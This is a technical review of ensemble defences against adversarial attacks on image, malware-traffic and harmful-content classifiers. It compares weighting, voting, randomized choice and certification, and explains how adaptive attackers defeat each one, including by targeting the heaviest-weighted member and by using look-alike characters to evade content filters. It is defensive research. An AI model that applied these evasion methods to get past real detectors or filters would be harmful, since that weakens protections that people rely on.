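NashAE, the malware detector that Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues present in *A Robust Ensemble Malware Detector Against Powerful Adversaries*, uses a similar game during training. It combines four models that classify encrypted network traffic: a logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a small neural network. The attacker chooses how much weight to give each of several attacks to maximise the attack success rate, and the defender chooses how much weight to give each model to minimise it.

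No exact formula solves this game, so the two sides take turns. The simulated attacker uses Bayesian optimisation, in which it tries a few sets of weights, fits a statistical model to the results, and uses the model to choose which weights to try next. The defender then does the same against the new mix of attacks. The process converged after about 15 rounds.

The attacks come from a substitute model, since a real attacker would seldom have access to the detector. The attack software leaves some traffic features unchanged and keeps the others within limits, so that the altered traffic should still follow the network protocol and work as an attack.

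On the public malware traffic dataset CTU13, NashAE and the earlier methods Omni and NashRL each detected more than 80% of attacked traffic when the attacker used a fixed, equal mix of attacks. Most simpler ensembles detected less than half. When the attacker could adjust the mix, Omni's detection rate fell to 22%, while the rates for NashAE and NashRL stayed at around 80%. A defence that does well against a fixed mix can therefore still have a weakness that an attacker will find by changing the proportions.

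The abstract's claim of a detection rate 58% higher than advanced methods appears to refer to Omni. NashRL was only 2.5 points behind NashAE on CTU13, but on the other dataset it dropped below 60%, while NashAE detected at least 75%.

These tests don't show how NashAE would handle an unfamiliar attack, because the attacker could only reweight known ones. They also don't compare NashAE with its own members under the adaptive mix. Even the results on unattacked traffic are uncertain, because NashAE's precision and recall match, to four decimal places, those of one simpler ensemble on CTU13 and those of a different one on the other dataset.

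### Weights for each input

In both games, the developer sets the weights once and uses them for every input. *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2024) instead calculates new weights for each image. Its attacker is "multi-armed", meaning that the attacker makes several altered versions of the same image at once, and the defence succeeds only if it detects every version that fools the classifier. The defender has a set of ready-made detectors and no training data.

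Detector k outputs a probability q_k that the image is an attack. The defender doesn't know which detector suits the current attack, and so looks for a combined probability q that is not too far from any of them:

$$\min_q \max_k D_{KL}(q_k \,\|\, q)$$

The solution is a weighted average of the detectors' outputs. A standard algorithm from communication theory, called Blahut–Arimoto, finds the weights.

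Because the question has only two answers, the result depends only on the highest and lowest outputs. Every other output lies between them, so it is never the furthest from q. If three detectors give a 5% chance of an attack and a fourth gives 99%, a plain average gives 28.5%, but the minimax combination gives 54%. One confident detector can therefore outweigh three that miss the attack, which is useful if each detector specialises in a different attack.

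An attacker can exploit the same property. If three detectors output 99% and the attacker pushes the fourth down to 0.1%, the plain average is 74% but the minimax combination is 49%. With a threshold of 50%, one very confident wrong detector would let the attack through. Granese and colleagues tested only attackers who know the classifier and nothing about the defence. They argue that fooling several detectors would take too many resources to be practical, and leave attackers who know about the defence for later work.

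The experiments combined four small networks that take only the classifier's output as input, each trained on PGD attacks with a different loss function. The experiments also compared this combination with NSS, the strongest earlier detector of its kind. One of the four members missed every attack in one set on CIFAR-10. For that set, the chance that an attacked image scored higher than a clean one was 92.1% with the combination and 76.1% with NSS.

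The combination also did better than NSS on attacks measured by norms other than the one used to train its members, which is some evidence that it can handle unfamiliar attacks. It did slightly worse than NSS on small ℓ∞ changes. Its biggest advantage, 79.5 points, came at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.125, but that comparison favours the combination because Granese and colleagues had trained its four members at that budget, while NSS was trained at a quarter of it.

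They also derive an upper limit on the error rate for new attacks. The limit is the sum of the error rate on known attacks, a distance between the known and new attacks, and a term for inputs whose right answer differs between the two settings. The distance runs from 0 to 2. For an attack that looks very different from the known ones, the distance exceeds 1, which puts the limit above 100% and makes it uninformative.

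### Learned weights and unfamiliar attacks

A developer who has examples of attacks can learn the weights from them. ENAD, the system of Craighero and colleagues, takes scores from three detectors at four layers of a classifier, which gives 12 numbers for each image. Logistic regression then combines them into a single probability:

$$P(\text{attack} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\beta_0 + \beta^{T} s)}$$

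Here s contains the 12 scores. The weights β are fitted to clean and attacked images, so the same detector can have a large weight at one layer and a very small one at another.

Craighero and colleagues tested four attacks on two networks and three datasets, giving 24 settings. ENAD matched or beat every individual detector in 22 of them when its weights were chosen using the same attack it was tested on. The gains were largest on the harder attacks. For the Carlini–Wagner attack on a CIFAR-100 network, the chance of ranking an attacked image above a clean one rose from 89.0% with the best individual detector to 92.2% with ENAD.

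They then set the weights on a simple one-step attack and tested the system on the other three. ENAD had been best in all 18 of those settings when its weights were set on the same attack it was tested on. Now it was best in only seven, while the one-class support vector machine on its own was best in nine. ENAD's lowest score, 60.3%, came on a multi-step attack on CIFAR-100. On that attack, the same change in tuning cuts local intrinsic dimensionality to 31% but leaves Mahalanobis distance at 98%. The weights learned on the easier attack probably gave local intrinsic dimensionality too much influence.

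ENAD is the better choice when the developer knows which attack to expect. If the attack is unknown, a single detector may be safer, and Craighero and colleagues suggest voting or simpler averages as alternatives.

The ENAD paper says that its variety of detectors should protect it from adaptive attacks, but doesn't test any. These attacks may be easier than the paper expects, because an attacker only has to move the weighted sum of the detectors' scores across the threshold. A large change in one score can make up for suspicious values in the others.

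### Weights based on dangerous mistakes

Log-odds weights are based on accuracy, but in traffic-sign recognition some mistakes matter more than others. Gao and colleagues give each possible mistake a severity of 0, 1 or 10. Badly misreading a speed limit scores 10, and confusing two signs that both warn of pedestrians scores 0. A model's risk is its average severity over a set of clean images, and its weight is inversely proportional to its risk. The resulting weights were 0.573 for EfficientNetB0, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.126 for AlexNet.

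EfficientNetB0's weight of 0.573 is more than half the total, so the other two models can never outvote it. The weighted vote therefore always gives EfficientNetB0's answer, and its results on clean images match that model's exactly. The weights make a difference only when the system applies them to probabilities.

Gao and colleagues also prompted GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, for weights and got 0.419, 0.375 and 0.206, in the same order. The table shows the results for PGD with a budget of 0.03.

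| Rule | Accuracy | Most dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, AlexNet as default | 61.74% | 338 |
| Vote with risk-based weights | 60.74% | 62 |
| Vote with GPT-4o's weights | 60.90% | 63 |
| Added probabilities | 61.85% | 66 |
| Added probabilities, risk-based weights | 62.20% | 48 |
| Added probabilities, GPT-4o's weights | 62.36% | 58 |

With GPT-4o's weights, any two models that agree outvote the third, and EfficientNetB0's prediction is used when all three differ, so the weighted vote is a majority vote with a different default model. It made 63 dangerous errors, compared with 338 for the majority vote that defaulted to AlexNet. This strongly suggests that defaulting to AlexNet caused most of those 338 errors.

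EfficientNetB0, the best member, scored 55.47% in its own PGD test, but the vote in the second row, which always follows it, scored 60.74%, so the two tests must have used different images. Compared with that vote, summing the members' probabilities with risk-based weights raised accuracy by about 1.5 points and avoided 14 of 62 dangerous errors.

The study set the weights using clean images, without data from either attack. The risk-based weights still performed fairly well under both attacks, though they were barely more accurate than using no weights. An attacker who knows the weights can also target the model with the largest one, EfficientNetB0. If that model gives a wrong label a probability of 1, it adds 0.573 to that label's total. The wrong label then wins, because the other two models together can add at most 0.427 to any other label.

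*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses both tests more directly. Its system, ARHOCD, looks for hate speech, rumours and extremist posts that users have reworded or misspelled to get past a filter. The paper cites an earlier test in which look-alike and invisible characters cut a classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%.

ARHOCD first has a language model rewrite the post several times without changing its meaning. Several detectors then score the original and every rewrite, giving a table with a row for each version and a column for each detector. A trick that depends on one odd spelling affects the original but probably not the rewrites. Rewriting doesn't depend on the type of attack, so it should also help against new ones.

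The system then weights every cell in the table. A version of the post gets more weight if the detectors agree on it, and a detector gets more weight if its scores vary little between versions. A small neural network adjusts these starting weights for each post.

Chai and colleagues also train this network under attack. They generate adversarial posts and use them to train the detectors while the weighting network stays fixed, then train the weighting network while the detectors stay fixed, and repeat. The detectors and the weighting network have separate training data, so the weights aren't based on how the detectors perform on posts they have already learned. In tests on three datasets, with known and new attacks, they report better accuracy than earlier methods.

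The starting weights favor consistent detectors, which are not always accurate. A detector that misses the meaning of a post will give every rewrite the same low score and so receive a high weight. If several detectors fail in the same way, their agreement raises their weights further. The weighting network has to learn to correct this, and it can do so only for failures that appear in its training data.

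### Training members to fail differently

Weights can't help much if every member makes the same mistake, so some developers change the members instead. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, train all the members together and reward them for spreading their doubts differently. Their method, ADP, minimises

$$\sum_{k} \mathcal{L}(F_k(x), y) \;-\; \alpha\, H(\bar F(x)) \;-\; \beta \log \det\big(\tilde M^{T} \tilde M\big)$$

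The first term is the members' usual loss. H is the entropy of their average prediction, which is higher when the probability is more spread out. ADP builds the matrix M̃ by removing the correct label's probability from each member's prediction and scaling the rest to length one. With two members, the determinant is 1 if they give their remaining probability to completely different labels and 0 if they spread it in the same way.

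One member might mistake a stop sign for "yield" and another might mistake it for a speed limit. If an attack fools both, their wrong votes go to different labels, and a third member that still outputs "stop" prevents a wrong majority. ADP leaves the right label out of the matrix so that the members can differ without becoming less accurate. But it controls only their outputs on training images, and an attack can still move all of them towards the same label. Rathbun and colleagues note that adversarial examples transferred well between the members of such ensembles, and that later attacks broke these ensembles.

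DVERGE, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), trains the members to differ in the internal features behind their outputs. For example, it slightly changes a picture of a cat until member A's internal features resemble those for a frog. The picture still looks like a cat, and member B learns to label it "cat". The members then swap roles. Each learns to ignore the patterns that fool the others, so an attack on one is less likely to transfer. An attacker who targets all the members together doesn't need transfer, so the designers also combine DVERGE with adversarial training.

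*Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (Deng and Mu, 2023) introduces iGAT, a training method that starts from attacks on the whole ensemble. iGAT divides the hardest adversarial examples among the members so that each can specialise, instead of training every member on all of them. An extra penalty targets the members' worst errors. Deng and Mu report improvements of up to 17% from adding iGAT to existing ensembles.

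ADP trains the members to differ on ordinary images, while DVERGE and iGAT rely on altered images during training. An unfamiliar attack could still make the members share errors again, and none of the three methods adjusts the final vote to allow for this.

### Choosing one member instead of voting

If the members specialise, the right answer will often be in the minority, and a majority vote will discard it. In Synergy of Experts, by Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2022), each member outputs a label and an estimate of how likely that label is to be right. The system uses the label with the highest estimate instead of taking a vote, so one correct member out of five can be enough. In training, the members learn to cover one another's weak areas, so none has to resist every attack.

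Like the minimax combination of Granese and colleagues, the method sets new weights for each input, but it gives all the weight to one member. Cui and colleagues report that it outperformed several voting ensembles, both when the attacker knew the models and when the attacks were generated using other models.

The output then depends on the confidence estimates. Suppose one member correctly outputs "stop" with an estimate of 80%, and the other four are wrong but less confident. The system outputs "stop", while a majority vote could have been wrong. But if an attacker raises one of the wrong members' estimates to 85%, the system outputs that member's label, even if the other four now all output "stop". Under a majority vote, the attacker would have to make three of the five members agree on the same wrong label.

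## Attackers who target the whole ensemble

Errors that look independent under a fixed attack may not stay independent once an attacker searches for inputs that defeat several members together.

### Why low transfer is not enough

Take one image and two classifiers, A and B. Let S_A be the set of all changes within the budget that make A mislabel the image, and let S_B be the same set for B. A test with a fixed attack on A picks one change from S_A without regard to B, and then checks whether it also lies in S_B. An attacker who targets both classifiers can use any change that lies in both sets:

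$$\delta \in S_A \cap S_B$$

The fixed attack therefore gives a lower limit on how often A and B can fail together. Suppose it makes one change per image that fools A, and these changes also fool B on 13 of 100 images. On the other 87, a different change might still fool both. If the attacker had 20 independent changes that fool A, each with a 13% chance of fooling B, at least one would fool both 94% of the time. Real changes are not independent, but an attacker who uses both classifiers' gradients can search for a change that fools both instead of relying on chance.

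Dbouk and Shanbhag, in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that low transfer gave little protection to three CIFAR-10 classifiers attacked together. The classifiers were trained with DVERGE to make attacks less likely to transfer between them. Each one correctly labelled about 87% of the images made to fool another member, but none of the images made to fool itself. Dbouk and Shanbhag then attacked all three together at a budget of 8/255, with the system choosing one member at random for each image. Its accuracy was 14.88%, so on average about 85% of the members mislabelled an attacked image.

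### Three combinations of weak defences

In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), Berkeley researchers tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They took up to 100 images per dataset that the classifier normally labels correctly and searched for small changes that would cause a wrong label despite each defence.

One of the defences was feature squeezing, which makes two simplified copies of the image. One copy has fewer colour levels, which removes small changes to many pixels, and the other is median-filtered, which removes large changes to a few. The system flags the image if the classifier's label probabilities for the original and the copies differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% detection accuracy on a test set in which half the images were clean and half were made with two fixed attacks.

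The researchers also tested the ensemble of specialists and a set of three detectors that other groups had designed separately. The table gives the average ℓ2 norm of the successful changes, so a larger number means a stronger defence.

| Defence | Dataset | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
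| Ensemble of specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors, any flag | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

The attacks on feature squeezing and on the specialists succeeded on every image. On MNIST, fooling the two squeezing methods together required a change 23% larger than fooling colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, fooling the combination required a smaller change than fooling colour reduction alone. This is odd, because an image that gets past the combination will nearly always fool the colour-reduced copy too. The attack on colour reduction alone probably missed smaller changes that would have worked. The other attacks may have done the same, so all the figures in the table are upper limits on the change needed. They show that each defence fails but rank the defences only roughly.

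The attacker had to make changes 81% larger to fool the specialists than to fool the undefended classifier. Part of that increase may come from the test, since the attack on the specialists had to produce one particular wrong label, while the attack on the undefended classifier could apparently produce any wrong label.

The three detectors are the best test of combining unrelated parts. Two are networks, one taking the image as input and the other the classifier's internal features. The third estimates how unusual the features in the last hidden layer are. An average ℓ2 change of 0.18 was enough to evade all three, well within the usual budget of 0.5. The next table shows how often examples made to evade one detector also evaded the others.

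| Detector the attack targets | Evades the image network | Evades the feature network | Evades the density estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Feature network | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density estimate | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The researchers suggest that this transfer explains why the combination added so little. It can't be the whole explanation, because transfer was weak from some detectors to others. The any-flag rule would have caught at least 82% of the examples made to evade the density estimate, since at most 18% could have evaded all three detectors. It would have caught at least 57% of those made to evade the image network and 49% of those made to evade the feature network. A developer who tested the ensemble with these examples would have concluded that it caught at least half to four fifths of attacks, depending on which detector they targeted. The attack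 on all three at once didn't need transfer, and it succeeded with only slightly larger changes.

### A majority of adversarially trained models

Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, got a more favourable result from a majority vote among adversarially trained classifiers. One of these used the standard method, and two others used its variants TRADES and MART, which have different loss functions. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to about 8/255. The attack is a shortened version of AutoAttack, adapted to target the whole voting ensemble.

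| System | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.94% |
| TRADES | 54.08% |
| MART | 54.86% |
| Majority of three TRADES models | 54.9% |
| Majority of two TRADES models and one standard | 56.03% |
| Majority of TRADES, MART and standard | 57.32% |

The mixed vote beat its best member by about 2.5 points. Replacing a TRADES model with the much weaker standard model also raised the score, although weak members usually lower the score of a majority vote.

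If the members' errors were independent at these accuracies, the majority would be right only 53.0% of the time, less than the best member. The measured vote did better because each member's accuracy is measured on the change that is worst for that member, and one image can't contain three different worst changes, so an attacker has to compromise to defeat the vote. When Devvrit and colleagues attacked the sum of the three models' scores, TRADES labelled 65.5% of the resulting images correctly and MART 66.8%, about 12 points more than each did under attacks aimed at it alone.

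The changes that an attack produced also differed in direction from one member to another. Devvrit and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the changes for two models, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The cosine averaged 0.485 for two TRADES models and 0.20 for a TRADES model and a standard one.

This ensemble differs from the 2017 defences mainly in having stronger members. An adaptive attacker could fool each member of the earlier defences on nearly every image, so combining them could help only on images where no single change fooled enough members at once. The adversarially trained models each resisted attack on about half the images, regardless of the other members. When two of the three resist every change to an image, the vote on that image is safe, even from an attacker who knows everything about the ensemble.

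The size of the gain depends on the attack. A vote has no gradient, so earlier researchers had attacked the sum of the members' scores instead. The mixed ensemble scored 65.22% under that attack and 57.32% under the stronger one that Devvrit and colleagues designed. A still stronger attack could lower the result further. Ties also help the ensemble a little. When all three members disagree, it picks one of their labels at random, so a single correct vote is sometimes enough.

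### Choosing three models from seven

Devvrit and colleagues then chose three members from a pool of seven adversarially trained models. Attacking all 35 trios is slow, so their method attacks only the individual models. It divides about 4,500 images among the seven, attacks each model on its share, and scores each trio by the number of attacked images that at least two of its members label correctly. A high score requires members that resist attacks on themselves and on the other models.

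To check this shortcut, they also ran the full attacks on every trio. The two rankings had a correlation of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In each of three runs, the best trio was among the three with the highest scores. The shortcut is therefore good enough to produce a shortlist, but making the final choice still requires attacking the whole ensemble.

The best trio scored 59.84%, compared with 57.6% for its best member, and it included the standard model, the weakest of the seven. Without the strongest model in the pool, no remaining model was far ahead of the others, and the best trio scored 59.2%, over four points more than the best remaining model.

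In 2020, these were the highest scores for CIFAR-10 models trained without extra data. The best single models have since improved by far more than voting added.

### A random choice that looked robust

In 2020, Pinot and colleagues proposed a two-member ensemble that chose one member at random for each input. The first member had ordinary adversarial training, and the second was trained on examples that fool the first. The ensemble used the first about 90% of the time.

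The original test adapted PGD to the random choice by following the gradient of the members' average loss. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that this attack can miss changes that would succeed. Suppose one change fools the first member, a different change fools the second, and the budget is too small to make both. Either change would succeed whenever the system chose the member it fools. Following the gradient of the average loss can instead lead to a compromise between the two changes that fools neither member.

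Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack that goes through the members one by one and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the system's expected accuracy. The table shows the results at a budget of 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Single adversarially trained model | Random choice, original test | Random choice, better-suited test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
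| CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

The apparent gains of 11 to 15 points became losses of 1.5 to 5 points. The same reversal occurred with all five network designs tested on CIFAR-10. Under the better-suited attack, the best policy was to always use the first member.

Running the original attack for longer wouldn't have revealed the problem. When Dbouk and Shanbhag ran it with ten random restarts on CIFAR-10, the ensemble's score rose from 61.10% to 62.95%. The restarts found changes to the images with a higher average loss, but those changes fooled the members less often.

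### When a random choice helps

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a random choice between two members beats the better one. Let e₁ and e₂ be the members' error rates under attack. Let q be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either member but no single change fools both. The random choice beats both members if and only if

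$$q > |e_1 - e_2|$$

The best policy is then to use each member half the time, and the error rate is

$$\frac{e_1 + e_2 - q}{2}$$

If the members' error rates are 45% and 50% and q is 15%, random choice lowers the error rate to 40%. If q is less than 5%, the system should always use the better member. No other mix is ever the unique best choice.

The attacker here can look for the most damaging change to each image separately, whereas the attacker in the earlier game with two detectors had two ready-made attacks with fixed success rates. This difference explains why the result here seems to conflict with the result of that game, where the best mix used one of the detectors 5/12 of the time.

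By the same analysis, the error rate of a random choice between two members can't be lower than half the weaker member's or than the better member's, whichever is smaller. The second member of the 2020 ensemble had no robustness, so its error rate was 100%, and random choice could have an error rate below 50% only if the first member already did. All ten of the original CIFAR-10 scores that Dbouk and Shanbhag retested (five networks under two norms) are higher than this limit allows, so they can't be correct. A developer could have found this out from the members' own scores, without designing a new attack.

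When the members are robust, the ensemble still improves accuracy under the better-suited attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained five small networks separately with ordinary adversarial training and chose among them at random. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 45.77%, compared with 41.99% for a single network. Their method, BARRE, trains each new member on attacks against the ensemble so far, and reached 47.35%. Training several robust models separately therefore gave about 70% of BARRE's gain. On two larger networks, BARRE gained 3.4 and 3.7 points.

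Dbouk and Shanbhag also compared BARRE with MRBoost, a training method for ensembles that average their members' scores. With four members, the two were within 0.1 points of each other on all three networks, although MRBoost has to run every member on each input. They point out that a single, larger adversarially trained network can match MRBoost's robustness with the same amount of computation. An ensemble that beats its best member may therefore still be no better than one larger model that uses as much computation.

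### An average that is worse than every member

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that choosing a member at random can't give a higher error rate than the worst member's, and they show that averaging the members' scores can.

In an invented example with two labels, an attack on the average produces the following probabilities for the right label. No other attack within the budget can lower any of them further.

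| Attacked image | Member A | Member B | Member C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.42 |

Each member labels two of the three images correctly, but their average is below one half on every image, so the averaged ensemble gets all three wrong. Choosing a member at random would be right 67% of the time, and a majority vote would be right on every image.

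Devvrit and colleagues saw a milder version of this. When they summed the scores of the TRADES, MART and standard models, robust accuracy was 51.9%, lower than that of TRADES or MART alone, because the standard model gave large scores to wrong labels. A majority vote among the same three models reached 57.32% robust accuracy.

Summing the members' scores sometimes works better than voting. Summing the scores of three TRADES models gave 56.4%, while a vote among three TRADES models gave 54.9%. Summing seems to suit members of similar strength trained in the same way, and a vote offers more protection when one member may be very confidently wrong.

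### Adaptive attacks on security classifiers

Malware and network traffic must still work after an attacker alters them. *CARE*, a test platform for security classifiers, enforces this with rules about which features an attacker can change. For network traffic, the attacker can change some features freely, must recalculate others that depend on them, and has no control over the rest, which stay fixed.

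The CARE researchers tested 12 detectors with 15 attacks and 8 defences on five datasets covering intrusions, malware, encrypted malicious traffic and spam. The detectors included ensembles of decision trees, ensembles of neural networks and mixtures of the two. They conclude that combining models does not guarantee more robustness, nor do existing forms of adversarial training against several attacks, and that an adaptive attack easily defeats simple ensemble defences.

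"Adaptive" has a narrower meaning here than in the image studies. The attacker uses a weighted combination of the changes from several known attacks and adjusts the weights to suit the target. A second version attacks a set of substitute models and relies on the attack transferring to the real detector. According to the researchers, existing adversarial training was enough to stop this version, so they concentrated on the first.

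Their own defence also adjusts weights. It trains a detector on examples from several attacks and searches for the mix of attacks that makes the result most robust. The measure it maximises is strict. An input counts as a success only if the detector is right about every version of it, one from each attack:

$$\text{DSR}_{\text{all}} = \frac{\text{inputs labelled correctly under all } n \text{ attacks}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

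A detector that catches 80% of the examples from each of three attacks could catch all three attacks on anywhere from 40% to 80% of files, or on 51.2% if its misses were independent. This share, rather than the 80% average, is the detection rate against an attacker who can try all three attacks on the same file.

The researchers report that this training protects against both several attacks at once and the adaptive mixture. However, as in the NashAE tests, the simulated attacker could only recombine known attacks.

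### What can be proved

An ensemble's measured accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy until somebody proves that no better attack exists. A certificate proves, for one input, that no change within the attacker's budget will move a classifier away from the right label, whatever the attacker knows. A classifier's certified accuracy is the share of inputs with a certificate.

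Certificates for individual members carry over to the ensemble in different ways, depending on the rule:

- **Majority vote:** the ensemble always gives the right label if more than half of its members have a certificate for the input.
- **Unanimity:** one certified member is enough to prevent a wrong label, because that member never votes for one. The system may still reject the input, and it is certain to give the right label only if every member is certified.
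- **Detector in front of a classifier:** if the classifier is certified, the system never accepts a wrong label. The attacker may still be able to trigger the detector and cause a rejection.

Suppose three members are each certified on two of the same four images, so each has a certified accuracy of 50%. If A and B are certified on image 1, A and C on image 2, and B and C on image 3, a majority is certified on three of the four images, and the vote's certified accuracy is 75%. With a less favourable overlap, a vote among members with the same individual accuracy could do much worse.

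| Certified members | Majority: right label | Unanimity: no wrong label | Unanimity: right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two on each of images 1 to 3, none on image 4 | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| All three on image 1, one on each of the others | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| All three on images 1 and 2, none on the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The same dependence on overlap limits any majority vote. An attacker can make the members' errors overlap more, but can't change which inputs have certificates, so the developer can work out the guaranteed score in advance.

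These guarantees are conservative, because an ensemble can be safe on an image even when none of its members is. If an attacker can fool any one of three members but never two at once, the majority is always right, but certifying each member separately would not show this. A joint certificate would have to prove that no single change to the image fools enough members to change the vote, which is harder because it requires analyzing all the members together.

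Averaging has a simple sufficient condition. For a given wrong label, let m_i be the amount by which member i's score for the right label exceeds its score for the wrong one. Let d_i be a proven limit on how far an attack can reduce that lead. The average can't switch to the wrong label if

$$\sum_i m_i > \sum_i d_i$$

If every member is certified in this way against every wrong label, so is the average. The average can also be certified when most members aren't. If the leads are 5, 0.5 and 0.5 and an attack can reduce each by up to 1, only the first member is certified, so a majority vote isn't, but the average is because the total lead of 6 is greater than the total possible reduction of 3. Majority voting can also be certified on inputs where averaging can't. If the leads are 2, 2 and 2 and the possible reductions are 1, 1 and 7, two members are certified, so a majority vote is safe, but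 the condition for averaging fails because the total lead of 6 is less than the total possible reduction of 9.

### Why a cascade can give false certificates

A cascade combines certified models by running them in order and outputting the label of the first one that can certify its own answer on the input. Later models can cover inputs that the earlier ones could not, but the chosen model's certificate does not cover the cascade as a whole.

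Suppose that member A can't certify its label for a clean picture of a stop sign, so the cascade moves on to member B, which certifies "stop". B's certificate guarantees that B will output "stop" for every altered picture within the budget. But the attacker can look for one of these pictures on which A does certify a label. If that label is "yield", the cascade outputs "yield" without running B, even though B's certificate still holds.

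The reverse can also happen. If A certifies "stop" on the clean picture, it will also output "stop" on the altered one, but it may no longer certify that answer. The cascade then moves to B, which may certify "yield".

A valid certificate therefore has to cover both the rule that chooses the member and the member's label. One remedy is to require the first member, A, to be certified at twice the budget. An altered picture at distance ε then still has at least ε of certified space around it, so A can certify "stop" there too, provided that its method finds every proof that exists. The cascade then stops at A and gives the right label. This doubling is the same factor of two as in Tramèr's theorem, and it means that fewer inputs will qualify.
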